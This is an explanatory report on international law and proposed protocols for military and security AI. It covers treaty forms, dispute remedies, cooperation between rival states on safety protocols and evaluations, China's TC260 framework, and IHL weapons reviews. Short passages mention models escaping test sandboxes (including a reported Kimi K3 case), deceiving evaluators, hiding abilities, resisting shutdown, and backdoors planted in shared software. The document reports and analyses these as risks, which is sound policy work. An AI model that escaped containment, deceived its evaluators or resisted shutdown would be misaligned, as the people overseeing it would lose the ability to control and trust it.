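# International protocols for AI in military and security uses: proposals, existing law and obstacles to enforcement

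## What a protocol is and what makes an agreement between states binding

International protocols for AI in military and security uses are common rules, some already agreed between states and many only proposed, for AI systems whose failure or misuse could threaten national security. Most of them govern what people do, such as who must approve an attack, who may launch a nuclear weapon, and who tests a model before others can use it. If two rival states promise each other to keep a person in charge of software that picks targets for armed drones, no international police force can enforce the promise, and no court can hear a case against either state without its consent. How strongly the promise binds them depends on its legal form, whether each state can see what the other is doing, and the consequences of breaking it.

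The word "protocol" has two meanings in this field, and writers often switch between them. Engineers and officers use it for a written procedure, such as the tests a laboratory runs on a model before release or the steps an operator completes before a drone may fire. Such a safety protocol may be voluntary or compulsory, and a company can write one without government approval. Diplomats use the word for a legal instrument, usually attached to a treaty, that binds only the states that consent to it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* distinguishes several kinds. An optional protocol lets some parties to a treaty take on further obligations, and each state ratifies it separately. A protocol to a framework treaty turns general aims into specific duties. The guide's example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, and the 1980 Convention on Certain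 Conventional Weapons (CCW) also puts its specific rules in protocols. Other protocols amend or supplement an old treaty, or settle how to read a clause. A treaty protocol could oblige its parties to follow a safety protocol, but two armies can also adopt identical safety procedures without having any legal obligation to each other.

Security-sensitive settings include weapons, nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which states monitor, authorise and use nuclear weapons), software that advises commanders, cyber operations, and tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Secrecy sets these apart from civilian uses, because the evidence that would prove compliance is often close to what a state most wants to hide. An aviation regulator can publish a crash report for regulators elsewhere to learn from, but an army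 that shows a rival how its targeting software decides when to fire also shows the rival how to fool it. Similarly, a full record of what a model got right about growing a pathogen would help somebody who wants to grow one.

### The legal forms

The basic rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. It creates no obligations for other states without their consent.

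A document's title is weak evidence of whether it is binding. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are taking on no obligation, yet the 1984 Joint Declaration of the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the states intended to create legal rights and duties. The International Law Commission, which the UN General Assembly established in 1947 to develop and codify international law, is now working out how to identify that intention. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, set out the approach that the Commission's drafting committee had reached by June 2026. A clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that the participants did not intend to bind themselves, though other provisions, such as a clause on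 settling disputes, may contradict it. Without such a clause, a reader has to weigh all the indications of intention together, including how the participants behaved afterwards. Some members wanted the disclaimer to create a presumption that the agreement is not binding. Others objected that this would let governments freely write binding terms and then disown them.

Most joint statements by governments are political commitments, meaning public promises that create no legal obligation. Detail does not make them binding. A 2025 report to the Commission, published by the United Nations, quotes the view that states may enter into very detailed agreements meant to have only political effect. Such a statement can still matter indirectly in law because, as some of Fife's colleagues noted, it may help show how its participants understand a treaty that does bind them.

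Customary law comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind states that have signed no treaty. For example, the United States recognises parts of the Vienna Convention as a restatement of custom, although it was not among the convention's 118 parties in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. A customary rule specific to military AI would need wide and consistent practice, which is hard to establish when states conceal what they do.

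The United Nations Security Council can also make binding rules. Under the UN Charter, members must carry out its decisions, so a decision can bind nearly every state at once, including states that had no part in drafting it. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but on matters of this kind the Assembly can only recommend. A 2005 Australian court judgment, quoted in the same United Nations report, listed Assembly resolutions among "non-binding documents". Some resolutions gain force later. The Assembly did not intend the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to bind states, but its provisions may have reflected customary law or become part of it.

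Finally, domestic law can bind a country's own officers and agencies more tightly than any treaty, because courts and prosecutors can enforce it. But it creates no duty towards another country, and the legislature that passed it can repeal it.

### Signature, ratification, reservation and withdrawal

Signing a treaty is usually only a first step. If the treaty requires ratification, a state consents to be bound when it ratifies. Until then, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, and it can be long. President Richard Nixon asked for consent to ratify the Vienna Convention in a message printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), and 55 years later the United States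 still has not ratified. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not yet be in force. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) records that the United Kingdom deposited its ratification in June 1971, but the convention entered into force only in January 1980.

A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some provision as it applies to that state. For example, a government might ratify a treaty that requires a person to approve every strike, but exempt missile defence, where crews have seconds to react. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a party that accepts the reservation gets the same freedom in its dealings with the reserving state. A party that does not object within twelve months is normally treated as having accepted. A treaty can forbid reservations altogether, and even where it does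 not, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Exempting all attack drones would presumably fail that test, but it is initially up to the other parties to object.

A party can withdraw if the treaty allows it or if all the other parties agree. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a party has no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. Withdrawal ends the duty to perform the treaty, but the state remains responsible for earlier breaches and bound by any customary rule with the same content. For fast-moving technology, the notice period may be the most valuable part of a withdrawal clause. A government that had agreed to keep people in its targeting process could lawfully remove them after leaving the treaty, but the notice period would give its rivals some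 months of warning.

### Binding, visible, costly

Three questions therefore apply to every arrangement between states on military AI: is it legally binding, could another party detect a breach, and would the offender face consequences? From here on, an obligation counts as enforceable only if the answer to both of the last two questions is yes.

An agreement's legal status is often a poor guide to whether states can check compliance or whether a violation would have consequences. A promise to announce missile tests is fairly easy to check even if it is purely political, because other states can watch for launches. A ratified ban on letting software choose targets may be impossible to check if the software runs in a bunker. The consequences of a violation need not be legal. A government may keep an informal promise because it wants something else from the other side, and may break a treaty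 because nobody is strong enough to punish it.

### One promise in five forms

For example, states A and B might both promise that a person must approve every strike, and A's drones might then sink one of B's patrol boats without anyone approving the attack. The sinking may well violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which would give B remedies regardless of any agreement about AI. The question is what the promise adds. B would first have to discover the breach, and the wreckage would not show whether an officer hundreds of kilometres away had approved the attack. Methods of checking are a large subject, so we will assume here that B has intercepted a message proving that no one did.

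If both states have ratified the promise as a treaty protocol, B can rely on the law of state responsibility, set out in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of the International Law Commission (2001) draft. The general commentary in the Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) describes the work as both codification and "progressive development". This leaves states some room to dispute whether a particular article is already law.

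A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy here because armed forces are an organ of the state, and A answers for them even if an officer switched off the approval step against orders. It would also answer for a contractor acting on its instructions. A might plead force majeure on the ground that the software malfunctioned. That defence applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control makes performance materially impossible, but not when the state's own conduct caused the situation or it had assumed the risk. A government that chose to field the weapon would struggle to avoid either exception. Necessity is perhaps the better defence. A could argue that it faced a swarm attack too fast for human approval and had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.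 The drafters of a protocol could exclude this plea in the text.

If the defences fail, A must stop any continuing breach, offer assurances against repetition where circumstances require them, and make full reparation through restitution, compensation or an acknowledgement such as an apology. If A refuses, B may take countermeasures, which means suspending some other obligation it owes A, for instance under an aviation or fisheries agreement. B must first call on A to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. B may use countermeasures only to bring A back into compliance. They must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and they may not involve force. The Commission's commentary calls countermeasures a feature of "a decentralized system" in which injured states vindicate their own rights. In practice, B decides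 for itself whether A is in breach, and if B is weak, it may have little to withhold that A would miss.

B's obvious reply is to let its own drones fire without approval, but it may not be legally free to do so. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a material breach of a two-party treaty allows the other side to suspend or end it. If the treaty has more parties, a state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as cheating on an arms limit might. But these rights do not extend to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. B's right to reply in kind therefore depends on the purpose of the human approval rule. If the rule exists to protect people from attack by machines, B probably must keep obeying it. If it is a limit on weapons,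 B may be free to match A's breach. The threat of that response is a large part of what would deter A, though carrying it out would leave both sides without the rule.

If a **Security Council decision** required A to keep the promise, A would be bound even if it had opposed the decision. B could use the same remedies, since the law of state responsibility covers obligations of any origin. B could also ask the Council to impose sanctions, but A could veto them if it were a permanent member, and so could a permanent member friendly to A.

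**If the text is a General Assembly resolution,** A has breached no obligation, because the Assembly only recommended human approval. B can seek a further resolution condemning the strike and cite the first one as evidence that a customary rule is forming. The citation will embarrass A somewhat if A voted for the first resolution.

If A breaks a promise made in a **joint statement**, it again breaches no law, and B has no right to take countermeasures, unless the text and circumstances show that the two governments meant to bind themselves. B can still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as recalling its ambassador, cancelling talks or cutting off exports that no agreement obliges it to supply. It can also drop its own half of the promise immediately. If A cares about the relationship, these responses may hurt it more than a formal claim under a treaty would.

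**A's domestic law.** A's prosecutors could charge the officer responsible. B could protest but could not demand a prosecution, and A's parliament could change the law the following week. The position might differ if A had declared to the world that it would keep the rule, because states can bind themselves without a joint text. The United Nations Treaty Collection gives the example of Egypt's unilateral declaration on the Suez Canal in 1957, which came to count as an international engagement.

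### Why B may never get to court

B might prefer going to court to trading countermeasures. Courts within a country have compulsory jurisdiction, but, as ELAC (2023) explains, no court or tribunal can hear a dispute between states unless all the parties have consented. The FDFA's *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), written jointly by seven governments, describes how states can consent to the jurisdiction of the UN's main court. A state can make a general declaration in advance, join a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, sign a special agreement about one dispute, or accept jurisdiction after the other side has filed a case.

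General declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction tend to contain exceptions for security matters. The United Kingdom accepts jurisdiction over many disputes, but its declaration (International Court of Justice, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2017) excludes any dispute about nuclear weapons or disarmament unless the four other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also consented and are parties to the case. Parallel Parliament's *International Court of Justice* (2017) reproduces the government's reason, that British actions on such weapons could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation". Inside Story reported at the time that the other four permanent members of the Security Council already refused compulsory jurisdiction on disarmament. China is not on the United Nations list of states that generally accept compulsory jurisdiction.

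A protocol on human approval between such states would therefore need its own clause sending disputes to the Court. Otherwise, B could sue only if A agreed to it after the sinking. The clause would let B ask for urgent provisional measures and eventually obtain a judgment that binds A and cannot be appealed. The FDFA handbook says that states usually make every effort to comply with judgments, though it was written to persuade more states to accept the Court's jurisdiction. If A ignored the judgment, the Charter would let B turn to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

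## A proposal for shared safety protocols between rival states

A state that cannot take its rival to court can look for rules that the rival would want to follow anyway. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in technical AI safety, the research and engineering that make AI systems safer or easier to govern. They focus mainly on the United States and China. All 22 authors work at universities and policy institutes in Europe and North America, so the paper offers only one side's estimate of what both sides could accept.

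In this proposal, cooperation means anything from joint laboratory work to two governments pursuing the same goal separately. A shared protocol can involve very little contact. For example, the United States and China could adopt the same written test procedure without their engineers meeting.

### Four areas and four risks

The paper considers four ways cooperation could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more useful, as training on human feedback did. It could help the rival more than it helps the state that shares its work. It could expose secrets about other technology. For example, two governments that jointly estimated how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to their networks might have to tell each other where those networks are weak. Finally, it could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by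 hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They weigh these risks for four kinds of work. Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much compute a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers shared computing clusters and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

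| | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Unlikely, as most methods only confirm existing claims | Often avoidable, if checks cover only what all parties already know | A real concern, as inspectors may learn about chips and site security | Backdoors that let a state fake compliance |
| **Protocols** | Little, if they codify existing techniques | Minimal, if all parties already have the knowledge | Little, unless they go into detail on national security | No contact with AI systems, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
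| **Infrastructure** | Possible, as the same tools can speed up other research | Limited, as all parties get the same tools | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, and tampering |
| **Evaluations** | Mostly indirect, as developers chase test scores | Possible, as methods that draw out a model's best performance can also improve it | Serious for subjects such as cyberattack | Privileged access to models and test systems |

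Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, although they do not advise against trying all four. Verification research scores well because it mostly confirms claims that somebody has already made. Protocols score well because their drafters write down what both sides already know and can specify an outcome while leaving the method open. For instance, a protocol might require that a model give no useful help with making a nerve agent, and each developer could decide privately how to achieve that.

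The analysis is structured expert judgement, based on published work, historical cases and the authors' contacts among AI experts. It includes no experiments or measurements of the risks. It also leaves the benefits of each area for later research, which matters because the safest protocol to share might not change anyone's behaviour.

### The candidate protocols

Bucknall and colleagues' leading candidate for a shared protocol is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would be unacceptable and what it will do in response. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish such frameworks. Four more companies joined later, and twelve had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety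 Policies* (2025). In China, seventeen companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments organised by a think tank under the industry ministry. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments could build on these commitments by jointly working out how to assess risks, where to set thresholds and what should happen when a model crosses one.

Only companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments create no obligation between states. It is also much harder to check whether a company follows its safety framework than whether it has published one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Vague wording was a major reason for the low scores, though they are perhaps natural in such a young field. Commitments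 too vague for outsiders to check are a poor model for an agreement between rival states.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* and its companion, *Indicator Risk Identification* (both 2025), compare eight developers. The former records no public safety framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Even the established American frameworks differ in terminology and in how companies apply them, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). A first protocol could be limited to agreeing on what the terms mean.

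Incident reporting has the same problem with definitions. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment and engineers shut it down a minute later. If one government counts that as an incident and another does not, they can honestly report different totals for the same events. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition, along with rules on which incidents to report, what information to include and who should receive it. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that never reach the press.

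In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A month earlier, six American companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal enforcement mechanism. The United States has proposed to China that the two governments notify each other of certain incidents.

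The proposal's third candidate is a standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Each developer would keep its own defences secret, but governments could agree on the general design of secure storage and on ways for an outsider to confirm that the defences are adequate. Countries already share standards for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own implementations private. However, such a standard would probably affect the two main rivals unequally, because it does little for a model whose weights are public. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights for anyone to download, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs private.

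Joint scientific reviews are the easiest of the four, and states have already produced one. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the British government led in 2024, involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. Such a review can help governments agree on which dangers are real, but it does not commit them to act.

### What survives in security-sensitive settings

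Bucknall and colleagues concede that protocols could reveal secrets if they detailed national security practices. They suggest that rivals cooperate on less sensitive areas instead. This is a reasonable way to start talks, but it leaves out much of what makes AI dangerous between rivals.

Tests for chemical and biological misuse are hard for rival states to share. Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers must test every advanced model, before release, for its ability to help a novice make a pathogen. A good test needs realistic questions and correct answers. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that such test sets may contain detailed instructions for making weapons. It advises evaluators to give the contents only to vetted recipients who need them, and to give everyone else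 an account of how they built and validated the test, with some metadata and possibly invented examples.

The institute distinguishes what evaluators can tell the public from what they can tell trusted bodies, such as allied governments, and what they can tell the model's developer. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly separates public information from what only trusted experts should see and what should stay private. A rival state is unlikely to count as trusted. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should withhold some categories of information even from other members of their international network.

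A protocol with a rival could therefore cover the testing procedure but leave each country to write its own secret questions. It might require qualified biologists to write the test, evaluators to run it with the model's safeguards switched off, and the developer to delay release above a certain score. But neither country could tell whether the other's questions were hard enough, and a government keen to release a model could set an easy test and truthfully report that the model had passed. Sharing the questions would solve that problem, but it would also reveal the instructions they contain and, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, provide a numerical test that anyone trying to build a dangerous model could use to measure progress.

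Secrecy does not always rule out sharing, though. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, even though few subjects were more sensitive. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

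A test set on pathogens is hard to share safely because its questions and answers are themselves dangerous knowledge. Methods for containing a model during testing are better suited to sharing, and governments might be able to share them without revealing much about what the model can do. Neither the United States nor China has much to gain if the other's AI agent escapes its test environment and attacks computers at random. But a detailed description of a particular test environment would help an attacker look for weaknesses in it.

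In *Time to Act*, Wallin and Reddie (2023) argue more broadly that methods for checking a military AI system can be separated from the training and engineering that make it perform well. Neural networks in very different applications have a similar structure, so a technique for testing medical software may also work on software for intelligence analysis. On this view, an army could explain how it tests whether a target-recognition program can handle unfamiliar images without handing over the program, though it would still have to keep the results secret.

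Wallin and Reddie also point to nuclear agreements under which enemies exchanged technical data. The protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for instance, provided for exchanges about the geology of test sites. Rivals can clearly trade some military information, but methods for checking AI systems are not as separate from methods for improving their performance as the argument requires. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, improves its answers on many tasks. Evaluators use the technique to find out what a model can do at its best, and developers have built it into some of their products.

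### Standard-setting as a contest

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that states sometimes use standards to gain an advantage, but argue that such misuse is "more the exception than the rule" and that the most influential standards bodies still function well. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, so that governments cannot use technical rules to favour their own firms. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and can then cite the trade rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China.

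The reply is fair for ordinary technical standards, but it may not apply to frontier AI, where the stakes are higher and a country could set a threshold that restricts its rival's models but not its own. Countries other than China have a motive too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to pace frontier development and for measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its competitive consequences as well as its safety benefits. Protocols that burden both sides about equally, such as a common incident form, should be easier to agree on than ones that decide who may train or release a model.

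### Joint testing among friends

Governments have made the most progress on evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues considered one of the harder areas, but mostly with allies and partners. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as name.

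The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot. The second, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), tested how well models' safeguards hold up in different languages. The third tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models attempted tasks in nine languages using simulated tools. Two other models judged the results, and people checked their judgments. The main aim was to learn how to run such tests, so the results provide little evidence about which models are safe. The United States is not listed as a participant in either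 of the later exercises.

Even friendly states had to decide who would run the models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the published records of all three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the tests and built the analysis tools. Some other members also ran tests, but the records show none by Canada or Kenya. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, which Singapore ran and scored with its own tools. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. A rival would surely insist on one, since it would have little reason to trust a score that the other side had produced alone. But giving a rival the models and test systems would create the opportunities for harm that Bucknall and colleagues warn about.

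In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. It covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The guidance is public, so Chinese evaluators can follow it without joining the network. It is probably the closest yet to the shared protocols in the 2025 proposal, though it is not binding. Smaller groups still run the tests most closely tied to national security. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the American and British institutes test their models before release. Microsoft said in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that only those institutes and their partner agencies have the expertise this work requires.

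Rivals can also test each other's released models without an agreement. The Standard reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test sandbox at the British institute in August 2026. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes how Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If two states had promised not to release models above some threshold, tests like these could expose some breaches, but they would provide no information about models that a company or an army kept to itself.

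### China's framework and its Western counterparts

China's closest equivalent to the Western safety frameworks comes from a standards committee, TC260, rather than a company. TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the national internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shares many of the Western frameworks' concerns. It warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, resist being shut down or break out of tests into real computer systems, and it raises the possibility that AI could improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

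Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly covers stealth and AI that speeds up AI research, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses TC260's 2025 version, which had already warned about losing control of knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them.

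TC260 calls for work on consensus guidelines for catastrophic AI risks and for closer international alignment of technical standards, which is close to what Bucknall and colleagues had proposed. But its list of dangers is much longer than those of the Western companies. It includes threats to ideological security, as the OhmyNews column *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* notes, and it treats export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk. Washington is unlikely to sign a protocol that describes US chip policy as a hazard, so negotiators would have to work from the dangers that both sides list.

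They would also be comparing documents with different functions. Western companies use their frameworks to decide what safeguards their own models need, while TC260 offers guidance to a whole industry. The committee asks developers to check safety during training but, as Zhao points out, does not give outside evaluators an enforceable right to observe those checks. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which could turn part of the guidance into an obligation under domestic law.

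## Treaties and laws that already apply, and their national security exemptions

Governments have legal duties when their armies use AI, even if they adopt no safety protocol. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all means and methods of warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross confirms in its *Frequently asked questions* that this includes AI. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban those weapons whether a person or a computer designs them. Newer laws written specifically for AI mostly exempt armies.

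### When software recommends a target

Suppose an army's software combines drone footage, phone records and informers' reports, and lists an apartment block as a rocket store with a confidence score of 90%. Before attacking, the commander must apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules in detail. The core of the rules is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States and Israel.

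Distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An apartment block becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, for example by housing rockets, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The protocol requires a commander who is in doubt to presume that a home is civilian. It sets no percentage at which doubt ends, and a score of 90% means little if conditions have changed since the developers trained the software. In April 2025, the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warned that training data can lose their value quickly once fighting starts, because each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other.

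Even if the building holds rockets, proportionality forbids the attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people sleep in the building, and some armies already use such estimates as one input. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes AI decision support as a further step towards turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds. An army could, for instance, allow any strike expected to kill fewer than ten civilians. That would speed up approvals, but it could not settle whether a strike is legal, because nine deaths might be excessive for killing one rifleman but not for destroying a missile battery about to fire on a city.

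Under the rule of precautions, the commander must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the time available. An officer may have hours to compare the software's output about a building with other intelligence, but only seconds for a launcher that is about to fire. The ICRC holds that people have to make these legal judgements, because the law binds the humans who use a system, not the system. It worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which may lead an officer under pressure to approve the output without examining it.

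There is some evidence of this from Gaza. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Analysts then examine whether each person is a lawful target, and more senior officers decide. However, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and says that its analysts must examine every target independently. IHL sets no minimum time for a check, but an army can feasibly do more to find out whether someone is a fighter than confirm that he is male.

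Outsiders can usually see that a strike has hit a home, but whether the strike was lawful depends on what the commander knew and expected beforehand, and the army holds those records. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for war crimes, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined it, and it relies on governments to make arrests.

### The weapons review, step by step

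Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review comes long before any attack, often in peacetime.

States first decide whether a system needs a review. The term "means of warfare" covers more than weapons. Buchan uses a definition that includes equipment with a direct effect on a force's offensive capability, and concludes that Lavender qualifies even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) lists software for processing target data among the things that British lawyers must review. The lawyers also record any decision that something, such as a new radio, falls outside Article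 36. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a separate targeting program might not be reviewed there unless it is an integral part of a weapon.

Legal reviews should start early, so that a state doesn't spend years developing a weapon that turns out to be illegal. British lawyers review a system when the ministry commits money to developing it, when it commits to buying it and when the finished equipment enters service. In an urgent case they can give their advice orally and write it up later. A state that buys a system from an ally has to do its own review, partly because the two states may have accepted different treaties.

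The lawyers first check whether a specific ban applies, such as the one on blinding laser weapons. They then apply general rules, including the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on unnecessary suffering, and any other international law that binds their state. They assess the system's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every abuse. For an AI system, they therefore need to know how the developers trained it and how it performed in tests.

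Article 36 lets each state choose who decides whether a new weapon is lawful. According to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States gave the job to a single official who consulted experts. In Britain, the reviewers are military lawyers outside the chains of command of the army, navy and air force, and two of them sign each review. The ICRC guide argues that an unfavourable finding should legally prevent the purchase.

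Reviewers can also approve a system with conditions, which will probably be the usual result for AI. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. The army would then have to write those limits into its operating procedures, and its commanders would have to follow them.

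A state must share its review procedures with other parties to the protocol, but it does not have to publish its findings. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2017), used a questionnaire to collect the procedures of nine countries, including the United States, which is not a party. The ICRC guide reports that most American reviews at the time were unclassified and available under freedom of information law.

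### Updates, secrecy and absent powers

Article 36 reviews are easier to apply to a missile than to software that changes every week. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the other side's sensors stop recognising them, and the developers update the software. This raises the question of whether the updated weapon is new and whether it needs another review.

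The ICRC wants another review whenever a modification alters a system's function or effects. Buchan also requires one after any material change, but rejects the view of some states and scholars that reviews must continue throughout a system's life. On Buchan's test, software that defends a network needs a new review if programmers modify it to attack the enemy's network, but a drone that merely becomes lighter does not. The tank update is harder to classify. The software's function is unchanged, but after retraining it might now mistake a farm trailer loaded with tyres for a tank. Only testing would reveal that, and the army wants the update before the next battle. Lawyers might solve this by approving a range of updates in advance, provided each one passes a fixed set of tests, but the enemy's next trick may well fall outside that range.

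The review also depends on evidence that the reviewers may not have. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". An enemy can also deceive a system that passed its tests, for example by changing how a school bus looks so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Companies hold much of the test data. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point out that the duty to review stays with the state even when trade secrets or a shortage of experts prevent it from reviewing a system properly.

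Many governments seem not to conduct these reviews at all. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so, although the protocol has 175 parties. Some may review in secret, but the gap is so large that many parties are probably in breach, with no obvious consequences. States drafting the protocol in the 1970s considered an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

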